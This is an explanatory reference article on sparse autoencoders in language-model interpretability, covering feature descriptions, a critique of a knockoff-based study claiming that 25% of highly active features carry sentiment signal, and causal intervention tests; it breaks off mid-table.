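# Interpretability illusions in sparse autoencoders: convincing feature explanations that fail causal tests

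## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does an explanation of it claim?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity, which is a long list of numbers, by adding up a few entries from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Each entry is a *feature* (some papers say *latent*). A feature has an activation, which is how strongly it fires on a given piece of text, and a direction, which is the pattern of numbers it contributes to the sum. Many features fire on texts that clearly share something, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers give these features short descriptions. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic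 Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of them.

Descriptions of SAE features are easy to believe, but some are wrong. An *interpretability illusion* is an explanation that looks convincing on the evidence used to form it but is wrong about the model. With SAE features, it is easy to mistake a description of when a feature fires for an account of what the model does with it. An SAE's inputs and training objective help explain why the two differ.

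### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. These numbers are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns this sum into a score for every possible next token. An SAE for the residual stream describes the model's accumulated state at a given layer, whereas an SAE for an MLP's output describes only what that MLP contributed.

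A natural unit to interpret is the single neuron, one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as those in some vision models that respond to curves and little else. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and we can infer very little about the input from the fact that it fired.

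The residual stream is even harder to interpret, because it has no neurons in this sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it as lacking a "privileged basis". In the middle of an MLP, the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which singles out those numbers. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. One could mix them all with an invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the weights that read the stream, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. So there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything.

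### Why one neuron responds to several things

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues from the pigeonhole principle that a network with more concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron. Its small example stores three colours in two numbers.

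A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. If each concept gets its own direction, a model can therefore store many more than $n$ concepts, as long as few are present at once. Because the directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of several others, and the network has to filter out this interference or tolerate it.

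Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network. They trained it to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions, followed by a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero), and varied how often each concept appeared in the data. When the concepts were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition can therefore arise from ordinary training, though the group thought it very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

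A neuron can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, although there is no superposition. The group had hoped to build models whose neurons each had a single meaning from the start, and gave up partly for this reason.

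The case against neurons is not settled, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list recent work that returns to them as the unit of explanation. But the argument from superposition motivates SAEs. If concepts are directions, and only a few are present at a time, then one might recover them by looking for a large set of directions in which each activation can be described using only a few.

### How the autoencoder works

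An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the model's activation vector for one token and computes how strongly each feature fires. The decoder adds the features' directions back together in those proportions. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x})$$

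and the decoder then computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, which has $n$ numbers, and $M$ is the number of features, which is much larger than $n$. The encoder has a learned weight matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$, a learned offset vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$, and a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Its output, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, is a list of $M$ non-negative activations, where $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$. The decoder has a learned matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, whose $i$-th column $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and a learned offset vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. Its output, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the rebuilt activation vector,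 and the difference $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the *reconstruction error*.

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the SAE, so as to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

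There are three common ways to get the sparsity:

- An L1 penalty makes $S$ the sum of all the activations, so every bit of firing has a cost and features that help little fall to zero.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero, with no penalty term at all.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$, zeroes whatever falls below it and leaves whatever exceeds it unchanged.

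The choice of sparsity method affects what an activation means. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) explains that L1 pushes every positive activation towards zero, including those of features that should be strongly on. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this because they select which features are on separately from measuring how strongly they are on. An activation is also meaningful only relative to the length of the feature's direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, because halving the activation and doubling that length leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore fix every direction at length one or multiply the activation by the length. A ranking of the "most active" features depends on some such convention.

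SAEs have grown quickly. In the run they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, using 8 billion recorded activations. Less than a year later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Some of the information that SAEs miss affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced the original activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% as much compute.

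The SAE's loss matters for the question of illusions mainly because it has no term for what the language model does next, only terms for copying the activations and for sparsity. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the features could, in principle, reflect structure in the training data alone, with no relevance to the network's function. They also worried that a very powerful dictionary-learning algorithm might recover information that the model itself can't access, which is one reason they used a simple encoder, similar in form to an MLP layer. That choice makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, so evidence that a feature matters to the model has to come from somewhere other than the SAE's training.

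### How a feature gets its description

An SAE outputs only numbers, so describing its features is a separate step. People first wrote the descriptions by hand, but language models now write most of them. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated method in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a description, admittedly imperfect, for every neuron in the older model GPT-2. Others soon adapted the method to SAE features.

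For example, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated it, marked the tokens responsible, and asked a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) to describe the pattern concisely. At their prices, a million descriptions would cost about \$200.

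The last step is to score the description on passages that weren't used to write it. In the original method, *simulation*, a second language model uses only the description to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In *detection*, the scorer predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

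A feature's description depends heavily on which passages the describer sees. Describers are traditionally shown the few passages that activate the feature most, which tends to produce precise descriptions that fit the strongest activations but fail on weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues note that this failure stays hidden if the scoring also uses mainly the top passages. Sampling from the whole range of activations can instead produce descriptions too broad to be informative.

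Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The description is therefore a good one, but the share ranges from 25% where the feature is barely on to 98% at high activations. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would think the feature more specific to Arabic script than it is. Looking only at those is partly defensible, because strong activations generally have more effect on the model than weak ones.

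### Where the phrase "interpretability illusion" comes from

The problem with top-activating texts was known before anyone applied SAEs to large language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, can seem to represent one simple concept when it encodes something far more complicated. They called this an "interpretability illusion".

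Single neurons were not the only culprits. Linear combinations of neurons, which are directions in the model's activation space, produced the same illusion.

They traced the effect partly to the data, since common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space. The theme that a neuron's top sentences share may therefore come from the collection rather than the neuron, and a search through other texts could suggest another label. As for the geometry, if similar sentences sit close together in that space, the far end of almost any direction will hold a cluster of them, and a reader will find a theme there.

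SAE features are directions too, so the result bears on them, although Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test any. A readable list of top texts is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special. SAE training does select for directions that are rarely active, which random directions are not, and scoring on new text catches some false labels, but not all. Gao and colleagues borrowed the word "illusion" for descriptions that are too broad, and cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well because the scoring mostly rewards a description for covering places where the unit fires and barely penalizes it for covering places where the unit doesn't fire. They expect this failure to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

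### Four things "positive sentiment" might mean

All of this concerns whether a description correctly identifies the *inputs* that activate a feature. Readers usually infer more from the description. Suppose a feature in a film-review classifier is labelled "positive sentiment". That label could be read as at least four different claims.

The weakest claim is that the feature fires on positive text, which the pipeline above tests. A feature is specific if positive text is present whenever it fires, and sensitive if it fires whenever positive text is present. Features are often more specific than sensitive. For instance, the Arabic feature misses some cases of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

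A second claim is that the feature predicts the label, so that someone who knew only its activation could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than by chance. Such a feature is *task-relevant*. Gao and colleagues tested for this on 61 classification datasets by fitting a simple classifier to one feature at a time and keeping the best. A feature can fire almost only on positive text and still predict the label poorly. For example, one that fires only on the word "masterpiece" would be silent on most good reviews. A feature for exclamation marks might predict the label fairly well in some collection of reviews without having anything to do with sentiment as such.

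An explanation may also claim that the model uses the feature to make its decision. Most people want this from an explanation, but accurate prediction alone cannot establish it. The activations can contain information from the input text that no later layer uses in that form. Lamsiyah and colleagues note, for example, that a feature may predict sentiment, support steering towards a sentiment, or mediate the model's own decision, and that each of these claims needs a different test.

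Finally, one might mean that changing the feature changes the output, which researchers test by intervening on the feature. *Ablation* sets its activation to zero, or to its average, and measures the change in the output. *Steering* raises or lowers the activation to influence the output. Bricken and colleagues did both with the Arabic feature. When they ablated it, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they prompted the model with a list of numbers and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced text that matched the label. This is fairly strong evidence for the causal claim about that feature, but the model had only one layer, so the feature's effect on the output was almost linear and unusually easy to follow.

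A feature's ability to change the output is not quite the same as the model using that feature. Artificially changing a feature can affect the output by pushing the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Ablating a feature that the model does use may also have no effect if another pathway carries the same information.

An explanation that predicts when a feature fires is a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL fired on all and only the texts picked out by GPT-4's descriptions, and whether they had the causal roles those descriptions implied. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little to no causal efficacy. For SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation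 between how well a feature's description predicted where it fired and how easily they could describe its effect on the output. One feature made the model produce words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it.

So a figure about SAE features is hard to interpret without knowing which of these claims it tests. The finding that only about 25% of highly active features are relevant to sentiment classification concerns prediction. It comes from a statistical test on labelled text, with no intervention on the model.

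## Where does the 25% figure come from, and what does it show?

The figure comes from one experiment on one small language model. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) ran film reviews through the model, took the 512 SAE features with the highest average activation, and tested which carried information about whether a review was positive or negative. The test selected 129 features, or 25.2%. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of highly active features carry task-relevant signal and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations".

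The test gives fairly good evidence that many of the 129 selected features carry information about sentiment, but almost no evidence that the other 383 lack it, because the method limits false positives but not false negatives. The experiment also didn't measure the model's behavior, so it doesn't show which features the model uses.

### The set-up

The model was Pythia-70M, a next-token predictor that is small by current standards, with 70 million parameters. Enkhbayar used a publicly released SAE with 32,768 features for the residual stream after layer 3. The text was 4,096 samples from SST-2 (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), a standard collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

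The test uses the correlation between every pair of features, and 4,096 sentences are too few to estimate these correlations reliably for 32,768 features. Enkhbayar therefore kept the 512 features with the highest average activation over the reviews and dropped the other 98.4%.

The study was motivated by a real weakness in how interpretability researchers look for features. Enkhbayar complains that they often pick features that look meaningful, or that correlate with a task, without correcting for the number they searched through. If none of the 32,768 features had anything to do with sentiment, and a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,600 would still pass by chance.

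The proposed correction is to control the *false discovery rate* (FDR), which is the expected share of false positives among the features a test selects:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of uninformative features selected}}{\text{number of features selected}}\right]$$

The fraction counts as zero if the test selects nothing. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, explain that if a procedure with a 10% FDR makes 100 discoveries, we can expect at most 10 of them to be false. This limit applies to the average, and the share of false discoveries in any single run can be higher. Enkhbayar's claim that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives" is therefore too strong.

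### How knockoffs work

Barber and Candès introduced a way to control the FDR using synthetic copies of the features, called *knockoffs*. Each feature's knockoff serves as a control. It correlates with the other features just as the original does, but has no information of its own about the label. If a feature predicts the label no better than its knockoff, we have no reason to think it contributes anything.

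The original method applied to linear models with at least as many observations as variables. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to almost any relation between the variables and the outcome. The extended version, *Model-X knockoffs*, assumes nothing about that relation but requires knowing how the variables are distributed. Enkhbayar used this version.

Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged, so that nobody could tell originals from copies by their values. The copies must also add no information about the label beyond what the originals contain, which holds automatically if we make them without looking at the labels.

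There is a known recipe for features that follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the table of activations, with one row per sentence and one column per feature, after subtracting each column's mean. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features. The copies are

$$\tilde{\mathbf{X}} = \mathbf{X}(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + \mathbf{U}L^\top, \qquad LL^\top = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

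where $\mathbf{U}$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $s_j$. The copy of feature $j$ then has the same covariance with every other feature as feature $j$ has, and its covariance with feature $j$ itself is lower than feature $j$'s variance by $s_j$. We want $s_j$ to be large, because a copy that is nearly identical to its original makes a poor control. Enkhbayar used the same value $s$ for every feature.

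The next step is a regression. Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label from a weighted sum of all 1,024 columns (512 originals and 512 copies), with an L1 penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. Each feature then gets a score,

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the original and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its copy. A large positive $W_j$ means that the regression relied on the original much more than on the copy.

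If a feature adds nothing once we know the other 511, the regression does not systematically favor the original over the copy, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of $W$ for such features behave like independent coin flips, whatever the sizes of the scores. We can therefore use the negative scores to estimate how many uninformative features have high positive scores by chance. If 11 features score $-t$ or lower, we should expect roughly 11 or fewer uninformative features to score $t$ or higher.

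The last step turns this into a threshold. For any cut-off $t$, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features with scores of $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number with scores of $-t$ or lower. The threshold $\tau$ is the smallest positive cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the target FDR, and the test selects every feature that scores at least $\tau$. The fraction estimates the share of false positives among the selected features. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly conservative, which the proof requires. The "+" in the rule's name, *knockoff+*, refers to this added 1.

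### From the scores to 129 features

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. At most 11 features could have scored $-0.158$ or lower, meaning they lost to their copies by at least the same margin. Eleven such features would give a fraction of $(1+11)/129 = 0.093$, which is within the limit of 0.1, but 12 would give 0.101, which exceeds it.

There must have been exactly 11, barring ties. The rule picks the lowest threshold that passes, so including the next score down must push the fraction over 0.1. Another positive score would only lower the fraction, so that next score must be negative. It could push the fraction over 0.1 only if the count was already 11.

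Enkhbayar also reports that 332 of the 512 scores were positive. Together, these numbers give the following breakdown:

| Size of the score | Original wins ($W > 0$) | Copy wins or ties ($W \le 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.158 or more | 129 | 11 |
| Less than 0.158 | 203 | 169 |
| All | 332 | 180 |

The top row is good evidence that some of these features carry information about sentiment. If none did, and if the copies were fair, the 140 features in that row would have split roughly 70 to 70. They split 129 to 11, which is far too uneven to be luck.

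A negative score doesn't show that a feature is misleading, however. An uninformative feature gets a negative score half the time, and the method relies on these negative scores to estimate the false positives. With another set of random copies, the same feature could easily get a positive score. Yet Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores, the lowest of which was $-0.445$, as "actively misleading" for the task, patterns that correlate with sentiment in this dataset without reflecting a genuine mechanism.

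### What counts as uninformative

The test should reject *null* variables, which Candès and colleagues define as those independent of the outcome given all the other variables. It therefore checks whether a feature adds information about the label beyond the other 511, which is a stricter requirement than being informative. Enkhbayar inaccurately describes null features as those with no true association with the label.

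Suppose an SAE has two features that fire identically on favourable reviews. Either one would help us predict the label, but once we know one, the other adds nothing, so each is null given the other. A test that made no mistakes would select neither, and we might conclude that the SAE had no sentiment features.

Candès and colleagues discuss a similar case with three variables. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, $X_3$ is exactly $X_1 - X_2$, and the outcome depends only on $X_1 + X_2$. Any two of the variables determine the third, so all three count as null, even though together they contain all the available information about the outcome. The problem disappears if $X_3$ contains a little noise of its own, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ then each add information about the outcome that the other variables don't provide. The group advises readers not to be distracted by such subtleties.

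Exact duplicates are probably rare among SAE features too, but near-duplicates are a more serious worry. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) points out that an SAE can spread one concept over several features whose scores depend on each other. Each near-duplicate adds a little information that the others lack, so none of them is null by the definition, but the amount may be far too small to detect with 4,096 sentences. An L1 penalty makes this worse because it tends to put the weight on one near-duplicate and drop the rest. *GRIP2*, a 2026 paper on knockoff methods, adds that the strength of the penalty determines which one is chosen, and calls this a source of arbitrariness. It addresses the problem by comparing many penalty strengths, whereas Enkhbayar used only one.

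The conditional definition is useful for choosing a short list of features to study, because testing each feature on its own would also select features that merely correlate with an informative one. But it doesn't suit the question of what *share* of features encode sentiment, because ten features that encode it in overlapping ways could count as ten, three or none.

The answer also depends on which other features are in the pool. Enkhbayar's test compares each feature with 511 others, but not with the remaining 32,256. A broad feature might pass only because it stands in for a more specific sentiment feature that was too rare to make the top 512. If the pool had included the specific feature, the broad one might have added nothing further.

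### What the test says about the other 383 features

Controlling the FDR limits errors among the selected features, but not how many informative features the test leaves out. A procedure that selected nothing would have an FDR of zero. The evidence for the 383 features below the threshold was therefore too weak to select them, but this doesn't show that they are noise.

One reason to expect misses here is how Enkhbayar set $s$, the amount by which the copies differ from their originals. The formula is twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, capped at 0.95. That eigenvalue is the variance of the least variable combination of features, and when many features are correlated, some combination usually hardly varies, so $s$ is small. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction "will result in very low power" when there are many variables, because the originals become almost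 indistinguishable from their copies.

Enkhbayar added a small constant, 0.002, to the diagonal of the covariance matrix for numerical stability, so $s$ can't be lower than 0.004. The paper doesn't give the value of $s$. If it was near that floor, a feature with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of 0.996 with its own copy, and the two would be very hard to distinguish by regression. Since 129 features passed, the problem probably wasn't that severe for all of them.

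A second reason is that the regression adds up the features' contributions. Candès and colleagues give the example of two coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. A weighted sum can't represent this. A feature for negation could have a similar problem, since we can't infer much about a review from "not" until we know which word it applies to. *SelectPFN* (2026), a paper on variable selection, makes the general point that knockoffs are valid whichever model is used to score the features, but their power depends entirely on that model.

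The signs of the scores give a rough estimate of how many features are informative. Uninformative features should have about as many positive scores as negative ones. At most 180 scores were negative, so at most about 180 of the 332 positive scores should come from uninformative features. That leaves at least $332 - 180 = 152$ informative features, or about 30% of the 512. This estimate is this reference's own calculation, not Enkhbayar's.

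The estimate is imprecise, and it is valid only if the copies are. If around 360 features are uninformative, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 19, so a range of two standard deviations on either side runs from 22% to 37%. That range includes 25%, so the data don't show that the true share is higher than that. But the 30% is an estimate of a minimum, because informative features can also lose to their copies, and each one that does makes the estimate too low. The reported scores don't set a maximum.

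The selected share also depends on the target FDR. With the same 512 scores and a target of 0.55, the rule would accept every positive score, since $(1+180)/332 = 0.545$, and the share would be 65%. That list would have too many errors to be useful, but the comparison shows that 25% isn't a property of the SAE. Using more sentences would probably also raise the share, since weak signals are easier to detect in more data.

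### How fair were the copies?

Everything so far has assumed that the copies are valid, but there are good reasons to doubt that they fully are. Enkhbayar correctly acknowledges in the abstract that the guarantee relies on a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of the features, despite stating elsewhere that the approach makes no assumptions about normality. Candès and colleagues likewise say that their own method only shifts the burden of knowledge from the relation between features and label to the distribution of the features.

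SAE activations can't be negative and most are zero, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. Feature 26371, one of the highest-scoring, was active on only 5.2% of inputs. A Gaussian copy of it has many negative values and almost no exact zeros, which makes it easy to tell from the original. This violates the condition that swapping the two should leave the distribution unchanged.

It is hard to say how much this matters. Candès and colleagues use approximate copies that match only the means and covariances of the originals, and they report preliminary evidence that the method tolerates errors in the assumed distribution. But matching covariances preserves only the linear part of the relations between features. Suppose feature B fires only when feature A fires strongly, and strong firing of A is an especially good sign of a positive review. B adds no information about the review beyond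 what A provides, so it is null. But in a regression that only adds up the features' separate effects, B helps to capture the extra effect of strong firing, and a Gaussian copy of B can't do this as well. B would tend to beat its copy and wrongly pass the test. Errors of this kind add false positives, while copies that are too similar to their originals cause misses, and we can't tell from the paper which effect was larger.

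*SelectPFN* mentions deep knockoffs, an existing method for variables that aren't Gaussian, which would be an obvious thing to try on SAE features. Gaussian knockoffs have done badly in at least one other case. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera found that they selected none of 89 features in GPT-2 on a grammatical task, while a test based on ablation selected six.

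An SAE produces an activation for every token, but the test needs one number per feature for each review. Enkhbayar also doesn't say whether that number is the average over the tokens, the maximum, or the value at the last token. An average over a long sentence would be somewhat closer to Gaussian. Using the last token would keep all the zeros and miss any feature that fired only on an earlier word, such as "dreadful". The choice affects what it means for a feature to be active on 5.2% of inputs.

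Finally, the copies contain random noise, so a second run on the same data gives different copies and different scores. *The stable false discovery rate* (2026) shows this with simulated data containing 220 observations and 24 features, of which 8 had a real effect. Across 256 sets of copies, the procedure consistently selected a core of features, while support for others depended on the draw. One feature with no effect also received substantial support. A common remedy is to repeat the procedure with many sets of copies and combine the results. Enkhbayar reports a single random seed, 2025, so we can't tell which of the 129 features belong to a stable core.

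The study also covers only one task and one layer of one small model, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The 25% figure may well be different in a larger model or at another layer of this model.

### Two numbers that add little support

Enkhbayar offers two further results as signs that the selected features are genuine. The first is a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.40, which is the average score of the selected features (0.363) divided by the average size of the rejected features' scores (0.067). The second is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. It was 1.79, which Enkhbayar calls a large and meaningful separation.

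But the groups were defined by the same scores that the comparison uses. If we put the highest scores in one group and the rest in another, the groups will be far apart whatever the scores mean. For example, if we draw a large set of random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero and select the top quarter, the ratio is about 2.0 and Cohen's $d$ is about 2.7, which is larger than the value in the paper. The ratio of 5.40 is higher than normal noise would give because the real scores have a long tail on the positive side, but the count of 129 against 11 already shows that asymmetry much more clearly.

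The other result is that a classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Enkhbayar measured this accuracy on the same sentences used to train the classifier. It is also unclear which classifier reached it, because the paper attributes the figure in one place to a model that used only the selected features, and in another to the model that used the originals and the copies together.

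A classifier can score above chance on its training sentences even when its inputs are noise. A linear classifier fitted by least squares, with no penalty, to 4,096 sentences with random labels and 1,024 columns of pure noise would get about 72% of those sentences right, because it has so many weights to adjust. With 129 columns of noise, it would get about 57% right. The L1 penalty in Enkhbayar's regression would reduce this kind of overfitting, but we can't tell from the paper by how much. Measuring accuracy on unseen sentences would have settled this, and it would also have tested the paper's expectation that features which pass should replicate on new data.

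### Why the most active features are an odd sample

The 25% figure describes the 512 features with the highest average activation, which aren't typical of the SAE. A feature's average activation is the share of inputs on which it fires multiplied by its average strength on those inputs, so this ranking strongly favours features that fire very often.

Feature 8905, which got the highest score, was active on 74% of inputs, but its average strength when active was only about 0.26. Feature 26371 was active on only 5% of inputs and made the list because it was twelve times as strong when it fired, at about 3.1. A feature that fired on one input in a thousand would need a strength of about 195 to match feature 8905's average across all inputs. Seven of the ten highest-scoring features were active on more than half of the inputs.

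This selects against the kind of feature people usually mean by "interpretable". A feature for the word "masterpiece", or for sarcastic praise, would have little chance of reaching the top 512. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the ranking may miss rare but important features.

The features that do reach the top probably respond to properties shared by most text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) mainly used Google's Gemma 2 2B to study *dense* features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had suspected that these features were artefacts of SAE training and had tried to remove them.

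To test that suspicion, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. So the dense features reflect something present in the model's activations.

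The group could explain some of what dense features track:

- how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text
- whether the token is a meaningful word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb) or a function word such as "the"
- which letter the next token will start with
- how uncertain the model is about the next token
- which of the current text's main ideas is active at the moment, so that one feature can stand for different things in different texts.

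More than half of the dense features remained unexplained, and the group suspects that some of them are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

These properties have little to do with whether someone liked a film, but they help a language model predict text. For example, it can't predict a full stop well without information about how far into the sentence it is. If the 512 features in Enkhbayar's pool include many like this, we should expect a large share of them to be irrelevant to sentiment. It would be a mistake to call that share noise, because a feature that is useless for classifying sentiment can still be important for the model's ordinary work. This is an inference from other models, since Enkhbayar doesn't describe what any of the 512 features respond to. The activity rates in the paper may also refer to whole reviews rather than tokens.

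Dense features are also a problem for the Gaussian copies. Sun and colleagues found that these features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that one fires when the model's state is on one side of a line and its partner fires when the state is on the other. A covariance only partly captures this relation.

### Prediction without intervention

Even without the statistical problems, the experiment would only measure how activations relate to labels assigned by people who read the reviews. Pythia-70M processed each review, Enkhbayar recorded the activations at layer 3, and a separate logistic regression did the classifying. Enkhbayar didn't change any features or check what the model would have predicted next. The experiment also didn't involve writing or checking feature descriptions, so the result doesn't measure what share of feature explanations are illusions.

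Enkhbayar accepts part of this, writing in the limitations section that the statistical association "does not necessarily imply causal importance". Elsewhere, Enkhbayar writes less carefully that the method identifies "genuine computational patterns" and features that are "computationally relevant" to behaviour. The test can't support either phrase, because its scores would be the same even if no layer after the third used the selected features.

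Guo and colleagues turn this into a general argument, and name Enkhbayar's method as one that doesn't test a feature's causal effect. Their simplest example has a state made of two numbers that are always equal, and an output that depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, so someone might conclude that raising it by one would raise the output by one. In fact, changing it has no effect on the output. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the two numbers stay equal unless someone changes one of them.

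In general, data on activations and outputs show only how a model responds to the kinds of variation that occur in those data. An intervention usually pushes the activations in a direction that no natural text produces. In that case, two models could have the same activations and outputs on every observed text and still respond in opposite ways to the intervention, so no statistic we compute from the observations alone can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign. Controlling the FDR doesn't change this, because it only makes us more confident about the association.

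The argument depends on treating the model as a black box. With access to the model's internals, we can compute how sensitive the output is to each feature, or change a feature and see how the output changes. Guo and colleagues did both with features ranked by another statistical method, in an example they chose afterwards as an illustration. They gave Gemma 2 9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

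## How is a feature's causal effect tested, and when does the test mislead?

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the feature's activation during a run and measure how the output changes. They usually measure the probability of a particular next token, or its *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Researchers can change the activation in several ways, and each can mislead them about what the model does without the intervention.

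### Ablation, steering, patching and attribution

Let $h$ be the model's activation vector at some token, $z_j$ the activation of feature $j$ there, and $d_j$ the feature's unit direction. Each intervention adds a multiple of $d_j$ to $h$, and the rest of the model runs on the altered vector. The interventions below are close to those Guo and colleagues define.

| Intervention | What it adds to $h$ | Effect on the feature |
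|---|---|---|
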